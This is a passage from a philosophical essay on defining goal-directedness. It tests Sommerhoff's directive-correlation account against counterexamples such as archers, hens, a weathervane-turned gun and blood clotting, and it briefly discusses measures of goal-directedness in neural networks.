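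Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less troubling. In one, a mouse is in a grid where every path leads into a black hole, so random movement achieves the outcome as well as any plan. MEG is then zero for falling into the hole, and the mouse's behaviour isn't directed at that outcome under Sommerhoff's definition either, because no pairing fails. In another, the grid has no cheese, so every mouse scores zero for obtaining it. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. A score of zero is reasonable if we read MEG as evidence, since nothing the mouse does there can affect whether it gets cheese. But a hungry mouse that searches the whole grid does seem to be looking for something, and we would have to put cheese in the grid and watch to show that.

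Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can store the same goal in so many ways that it has no recognizable code. But the result is weak evidence that the information is missing, because running a network on examples of both tasks would show which one it had learned.

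They accept, as a practical answer to their own argument, that a measure can be useful without settling what goals really are, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measure only where those assumptions are reasonable. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable.

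Rajcic and Søgaard are right that these methods can only find a goal among candidates they are given. *Final models* compares goals that the analyst lists, Kenton and colleagues search among the variables in a diagram, and MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions. But two people who agree on the candidates can still use the felt and the heavier shells to settle whether the gunner wants the hit or the ring. If no experiment could separate two outcomes, they can't settle which one he wants, but a gunner who aimed for one would then always act the same as a gunner who aimed for the other.

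## Cases the definition wrongly includes or leaves out

Even when people agree on which outcome to consider, Sommerhoff's definition can leave out behaviour that plainly has a goal or include behaviour that has none. Most of the philosophers who raised such cases were criticizing someone else. According to Tugby, Scheffler was criticizing the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who defined goal-directedness by the variety of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal. Douglas Ehring criticized Nagel, and Lowell Nissen criticized both Braithwaite and Nagel. Their cases still count against Sommerhoff's definition wherever it has the feature they criticized.

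### Going to a place that never moves

The definition seems to exclude some ordinary goal-directed behaviour, such as a hen walking to a feeder in the middle of a yard and reaching it from wherever she starts. If C is the hen's starting place and E is the feeder's position, changing C doesn't change E, so the second condition fails.

The obvious reply is to describe the environment relative to the hen's position. Let E be the direction of the feeder from the hen, and R the direction in which she sets off. From the south side of the yard the feeder is to the north and she walks north, while from the east side it is to the west and she walks west. A different starting place would therefore have changed both variables. Each resulting pair brings her to the feeder, but a hen who walked north from the east side would miss it. The two variables are also independent, because a hen can set off in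 any direction from anywhere in the yard. Blindfolding her would stop her heading from depending on her starting place, without moving the feeder.

The scheme needed the feeder's direction relative to the hen from the beginning, because the function F has to give the outcome from R and E alone. The feeder's position doesn't determine whether walking north will succeed, since that also depends on where the hen is. Biologists have separated the two variables in desert ants, which walk straight back to a fixed nest after finding food. When researchers glued stilts to the legs of ants at a feeding place, the ants overshot the nest, because the distance home was the same but each step was longer.

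Even with this reply, the definition excludes some systems that always end up in the same place. The independence requirement still excludes the ball in a bowl. Even the weaker form of the fourth condition excludes a clockwork car that always drives north, because a single heading is enough to take the car to the north wall of the yard from any starting point.

Habit is a harder case for the definition. Somebody who wakes in the dark reaches for the lamp with the same movement every night. If a guest has moved the lamp, the hand lands on the bare table. The movement doesn't seem to respond to anything, though the person surely wants the light on. The correlation appears if we look further back. If the lamp had stood on the other side of the bed last year, the person would have learned a different reach.

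Some actions depend on information rather than practice. Suppose a visitor reads on a notice that the red button opens the gate, and presses it. If the installer had wired the gate to the green button, the notice would have been different and the visitor would have pressed the green one. C is the installer's choice of wiring, which determines both which button works and which one the visitor presses. An action that looks fixed may therefore be part of a correlation over a longer period, which is easy to miss if we choose the wrong C.

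### Archers who usually miss

The definition leaves out an archer who aims at a target but usually misses, because the third condition requires every pair of R and E in the variation range to bring about G. Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories because they don't allow for failure. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already described machines with badly adjusted feedback that keep overshooting their targets.

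Sommerhoff's definition easily handles some failures to reach a goal because it covers what would have happened in other circumstances as well as what did happen. A homing missile that chases a decoy misses the aircraft, but it would have hit the aircraft if there had been no decoy. Woodfield pointed out in 1976 that theories of this kind should cover both, as Sommerhoff's had already done in 1950.

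Judging whether behaviour is goal-directed by what would have happened can also mislead us. In *Teleology*, Tugby develops Scheffler's example of a dog that paws at the door of a cave because it wants to get out. If it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opened and decide to stay. Woodfield considered adding a proviso that the behaviour would have reached its goal if no obstacle had been present. Tugby objects that nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the proviso means only that the dog would get out unless something stopped it.

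Sommerhoff's definition avoids this problem because it applies to a specific variable and range of values instead of excluding obstacles in general. For example, C could be the position of the door, and G the dog's paws reaching it. If the door had been in a different part of the wall, the dog would have pawed there, whatever the weather outside. But the definition avoids the problem by establishing less, since this correlation doesn't show that the dog wants to leave.

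An archer with an unsteady hand is a harder case, because no choice of range makes every shot hit. Suppose the archer shoots in the same four winds as the gunner, and each unit of wind carries the arrow 30 centimetres sideways. The archer allows for this correctly, but the arrow also strays at random. It has a 30 per cent chance of flying true. The chance of straying to the left is 20 per cent for 30 centimetres, 10 per cent for 60 and 5 per cent for 90, and the chances are the same to the right. Only an arrow at the exact centre counts as a hit. The table gives the chance of a hit for each combination of aim and wind.

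| Aim that suits a wind of | Wind −1 | Wind 0 | Wind 1 | Wind 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | **30%** | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 0 | 20% | **30%** | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | **30%** | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 20% | **30%** |

The original definition does not count the archer's shots as goal-directed, because seven out of ten miss. Requiring only that the response raise the probability of G would be far too weak. Driving to work raises the probability of a road accident, but an accident is almost never the driver's goal.

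A better repair keeps the idea of matching. In each environment, the response that goes with it must give a better chance of success than the responses that go with other values of C:

P(G | r(C), e(C)) > P(G | r(C′), e(C)) whenever C and C′ are different values in the range.

The archer meets this requirement because the highest figure for each wind is on the diagonal. The archer's 30 per cent is also better than the 20 per cent average for the best fixed aim. A commuter who drives the same way every day doesn't meet the requirement, because the driving isn't matched to anything.

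This comparative version still counts some behaviour as directed at outcomes the agent isn't pursuing. Suppose a walker shelters under a lone tree in thunderstorms and lies in the open on very hot days. The walker picks the more dangerous of the two places each time, so the behaviour matches the weather in the way the definition requires for the goal of needing a doctor, although the walker only wants to stay dry or get a tan. The original definition excludes this example because most such days end without harm. Once we accept small probabilities, any consistently bad habit can look like behaviour directed at harm.

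A minimum probability of success would exclude the walker, but it is hard to say what the minimum should be. Tugby mentions a similar proposal by the philosophers Manley and Wasserman, who require a thing with a disposition such as fragility to behave in the relevant way in a "suitable proportion" of cases. A threshold of one half would exclude the archer, and one low enough to include buying a lottery ticket would exclude almost nothing. Someone who picks six numbers out of 49 has about one chance in 14 million of winning, but surely buys the ticket in order to win. The numbers on the ticket don't match the draw in any way, but the buyer does choose a ticket for the right draw, and Saturday's ticket can't win on Wednesday. The purchase therefore meets the comparative version, by a margin of one in 14 million.

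Consistent errors cause a different problem. Suppose the archer's bow sends every arrow 30 centimetres too far to the right. In three of the four winds, the aim that suits the next stronger wind now has a 30 per cent chance of a hit, while the archer's own aim has only a 20 per cent chance. The archer therefore fails the comparative version, despite trying as hard as before to hit the centre. Ehring gave the example of a bird of prey that nearly always wounds its victims instead of killing them. By Sommerhoff's definition, the bird is directed towards wounding its victims, and the archer towards a point to the right of the centre.

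If an archer sees where the arrows land and corrects the aim, that slower correlation identifies the centre as the goal. But if a hunting bird keeps missing its prey and never improves, nothing in its present behaviour shows that it is trying to kill. Anyone who thinks it is has to appeal to something else, such as how its ancestors hunted, what it wants or what would do it good.

### Matching that arises by accident

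Sommerhoff's definition excludes a single lucky shot, but it includes a gun whose aiming rule arose by luck. Suppose a storm drops a weathervane onto a gun, where it sticks. The wind now turns the gun, and by chance the aim follows R = −3C. The gun meets all four conditions as well as the gunner did. Its aim and the drift are independent, and anyone could remove the vane without changing the drift.

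Such accidental matches are rare. If one of ten aims were chosen at random for each of ten winds, all ten choices would be right once in ten billion times. A wide variation range is very good evidence that selection, learning or design produced the match, but not proof.

Larry Wright made this kind of history part of the definition in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). On his account, an animal does something for the sake of G if the action tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. Philosophers call the second requirement a *consequence-etiology* (an etiology is a causal history). The gun with the vane tends to hit, but it turns because of where the vane fell, not because turning produces hits.

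Sommerhoff's conditions capture part of what Wright means by "because". The gun aims at −3 only in a wind where that aim hits, so each aim depends on the circumstances that make it work. But the rule that sets the aims doesn't depend on its own success. If the gun were given the heavier shells, which drift less, it would still turn by 3 metres for each unit of wind and would start to miss. The table separates these kinds of dependence and adds the case of an exact copy of the gunner that lightning has just created by chance.

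| | Response changes with C as the goal requires | Rule adapts if its effects change | Rule exists because it worked before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised gunner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gun with the vane | Yes | No | No |
| Copy of the gunner | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the left-hand column belongs to Sommerhoff's definition. If we read Wright's account as requiring a history of success, it correctly treats the gun with the vane as a fluke. But it also implies that the copy of the gunner isn't aiming at anything when it first fires, which is hard to believe, because the copy feels the wind, adjusts the gun and would correct its aim after a miss. The vane and the copy both lack a history, but they seem to differ in whether the rule can adapt.

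*Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* argues that intentional human action has no consequence-etiology, so Wright can't extend the idea from people to other animals by metaphor. For example, someone who tries a new remedy for a cold takes it because they expect it to help, but the expectation may be false and the remedy may have no tendency to cure anything.

Sommerhoff had a good reason for leaving history out of the definition. Biologists use natural selection to explain why organisms fit their surroundings, which would explain nothing if "fit" meant "produced by selection". Tugby notes that theorists in this tradition treat goal-directedness as a property of a system as it now stands, so a system that came together by accident can have it. The gun with the vane is then goal-directed in the same modest sense as a thermostat. That sounds odd, but perhaps only because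 we know such accidents are rare.

History does help to distinguish a goal from other outcomes. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) includes the Venus flytrap among its cases of mimicry, since the plant attracts flies by smelling like food. Let C be the place where a plant grows, E the position of its trap and R the direction in which a fly sets off. If the plant had grown elsewhere, E and R would both have been different, and the fly is caught only if R matches E. The fly's flight and the trap's position are therefore directively correlated with respect to capture. Wright can explain why capture isn't the fly's goal, since flies approach such smells because doing so led their ancestors to food.

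### Desires and beliefs

Woodfield would start explaining the fly's behavior from what the fly wants, if it wants anything. According to Okasha, Woodfield held that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve something, and that a broader concept covers processes caused by an inner state sufficiently like wanting. People and some animals have goals in the core sense, while a thermostat has one at most by analogy.

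This view easily accounts for failure, because the archer with the bad bow still wants to hit the centre and the lottery player still wants to win, however poor their chances. It also covers a search for treasure that nobody ever buried, a kind of case that is a problem for every purely behavioural account. Nagel's counterexample was a tadpole developing into a frog. He considered this development clearly goal-directed, but could find nothing in the tadpole's genetic material that resembled a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but thinks Woodfield may still be right that biologists' talk of goals contains some anthropomorphism.

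Hill and colleagues object to building any such explanation into the definition. Researchers disagree about whether birds build nests by following a few simple rules or need memory and learning. If behaviour had to come from something like a belief to count as goal-directed, we would have to settle that dispute before we could say whether nest-building has a goal. Hill and colleagues therefore treat beliefs and desires as special cases and start from processes without them, such as blood clotting.

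Sommerhoff's best reply to Woodfield is that we must also explain what makes one state of an animal's brain a desire for water and another a desire for salt. A natural answer is that the desire for water leads the animal to do whatever gets it water in a wide range of circumstances, which is a directive correlation. If that is right, defining goals by desires still relies on directive correlation. Tugby raises a similar worry in *Teleology* about explaining goals by intentions, since the notion of intention may already involve goal-directedness.

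Tugby asks of theories like Sommerhoff's whether a dog has the goal of leaving because it would go through an open door, or would go through because it has that goal. He suspects the latter, and concludes that goal-directedness may be a basic, irreducible property. Sommerhoff has a straightforward answer for a thermostat, because its wiring determines what it would do in other weather. For the dog, the answer would require a description of its nervous system. Nobody can yet give that description in full, but this doesn't show that it would have to mention goals.

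Woodfield's account still does better than Sommerhoff's when someone acts on a false belief. Suppose a student takes a lucky coin to an exam in order to pass. The coin doesn't affect the result, so no choice of coin matches any choice of questions, and even the comparative version of the definition fails. The student would stop carrying the coin if persuaded that it didn't work, which shows that the behaviour depends on a belief about passing. But this correlation is between the behaviour and the belief, and we would need to know the belief's content to identify the goal.

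### Whether a goal has to do some good

Bedau thinks a ball in a bowl lacks a goal because its return to the bottom need not benefit anything. His argument is about systems theories in general. He names Sommerhoff only in a list of these theories and as the source of Nagel's independence requirement.

To test the idea, Bedau imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble in a bowl-shaped organ, and a person who puts a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. The marble moves exactly as before, but it now belongs to a system with a goal. Bedau thinks this is at least partly because the creature or person benefits. Being part of a larger system wouldn't be enough, because a complicated solar system can contain simple equilibrium systems without having any goal.

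The solar system example doesn't count against Sommerhoff, however, because a solar system, though complicated, contains no response that has to match anything. When the ground tilts, the marble moves and the creature shifts its legs. That shift has to match the tilt, since one that suits a tilt to the left would make the creature fall over if the ground tilted to the right. Adding the creature therefore adds both a benefit and a directive correlation, so we can't tell from the example which of them made the difference.

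Bedau's and Sommerhoff's views disagree about the gun and its vane if the gun is on an abandoned range, where it still corrects for every wind but hitting the target benefits nobody. On Bedau's view the gun has no goal, though it could acquire one if an army moved in and found the hits useful. Sommerhoff would say that the gun is directed towards the target in both cases, and that the army has only given people a reason to care whether it hits.

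According to Bedau, water is good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it. A vortex in a draining bath also needs a flow of water to continue, but the water isn't good for it because it has no interests. Bedau admits that explaining this difference would require a theory of value. He treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, and adds in a note that it may be enough that someone believed or intended that the system would be useful.

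The flytrap shows why benefit isn't sufficient for goal-directedness. Bedau allows the benefit to go to something outside the system, as when a steam engine's governor helps the engine's users. The fly's capture meets his condition because it benefits the plant, but getting caught isn't the fly's goal. Sommerhoff could exclude this case with his idea of integration, in which an organism's separate correlations contribute to its survival and reproduction. Approaching food usually helps a fly survive and reproduce, while approaching a trap doesn't. This criterion replaces "good" with something a biologist can measure, but it doesn't explain why survival should be the standard.

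Barandiaran and Rama explain the standards that make error possible by how a living system maintains itself now, not by its evolutionary history. An animal that lightning had copied by chance would therefore have goals at once, because it would already be keeping itself alive. The gun with the vane would have none, because hitting the target doesn't help keep the gun in existence. This account justifies ending Sommerhoff's hierarchy at survival, but it excludes the thermostat, which he and the engineers wanted to include.

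Hill and colleagues treat mistakes as central to goal-directedness, and their main example fits Sommerhoff's scheme closely. When an injury breaks a blood vessel, platelets react to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that the damage exposes, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call such an indicator a *marker*. In Sommerhoff's terms, C is the injury, E is the place where blood is escaping, R is the place where a clot forms, and the marker connects C to R. R must match E because a clot somewhere else wouldn't stop the bleeding.

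A marker can be part of the thing it indicates or separate from it, but the two have to occur together reliably. Animals inherit some markers and learn others. For example, an animal can learn to look for food when it hears a sound that regularly comes before it. Animals also use some markers to know when to stop. An animal stops eating when its stomach is full, hours before the food has nourished its tissues. It would grossly overeat if it waited for the nourishment, so, like the gunner, it acts on an earlier sign of the outcome.

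Because the response depends on the marker, it also occurs when the marker appears without its usual cause. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same amino acids when there is no injury to seal, and the resulting clot may block the artery. In Sommerhoff's terms, this case lies outside the variation range because the clot no longer matches an escape of blood. The clot is a mistake if G is to stop bleeding, but not if G is to form a clot wherever those amino acids appear. Hill and colleagues choose the first goal because an organism has to stop blood loss to survive, but the definition itself gives no reason to prefer it.
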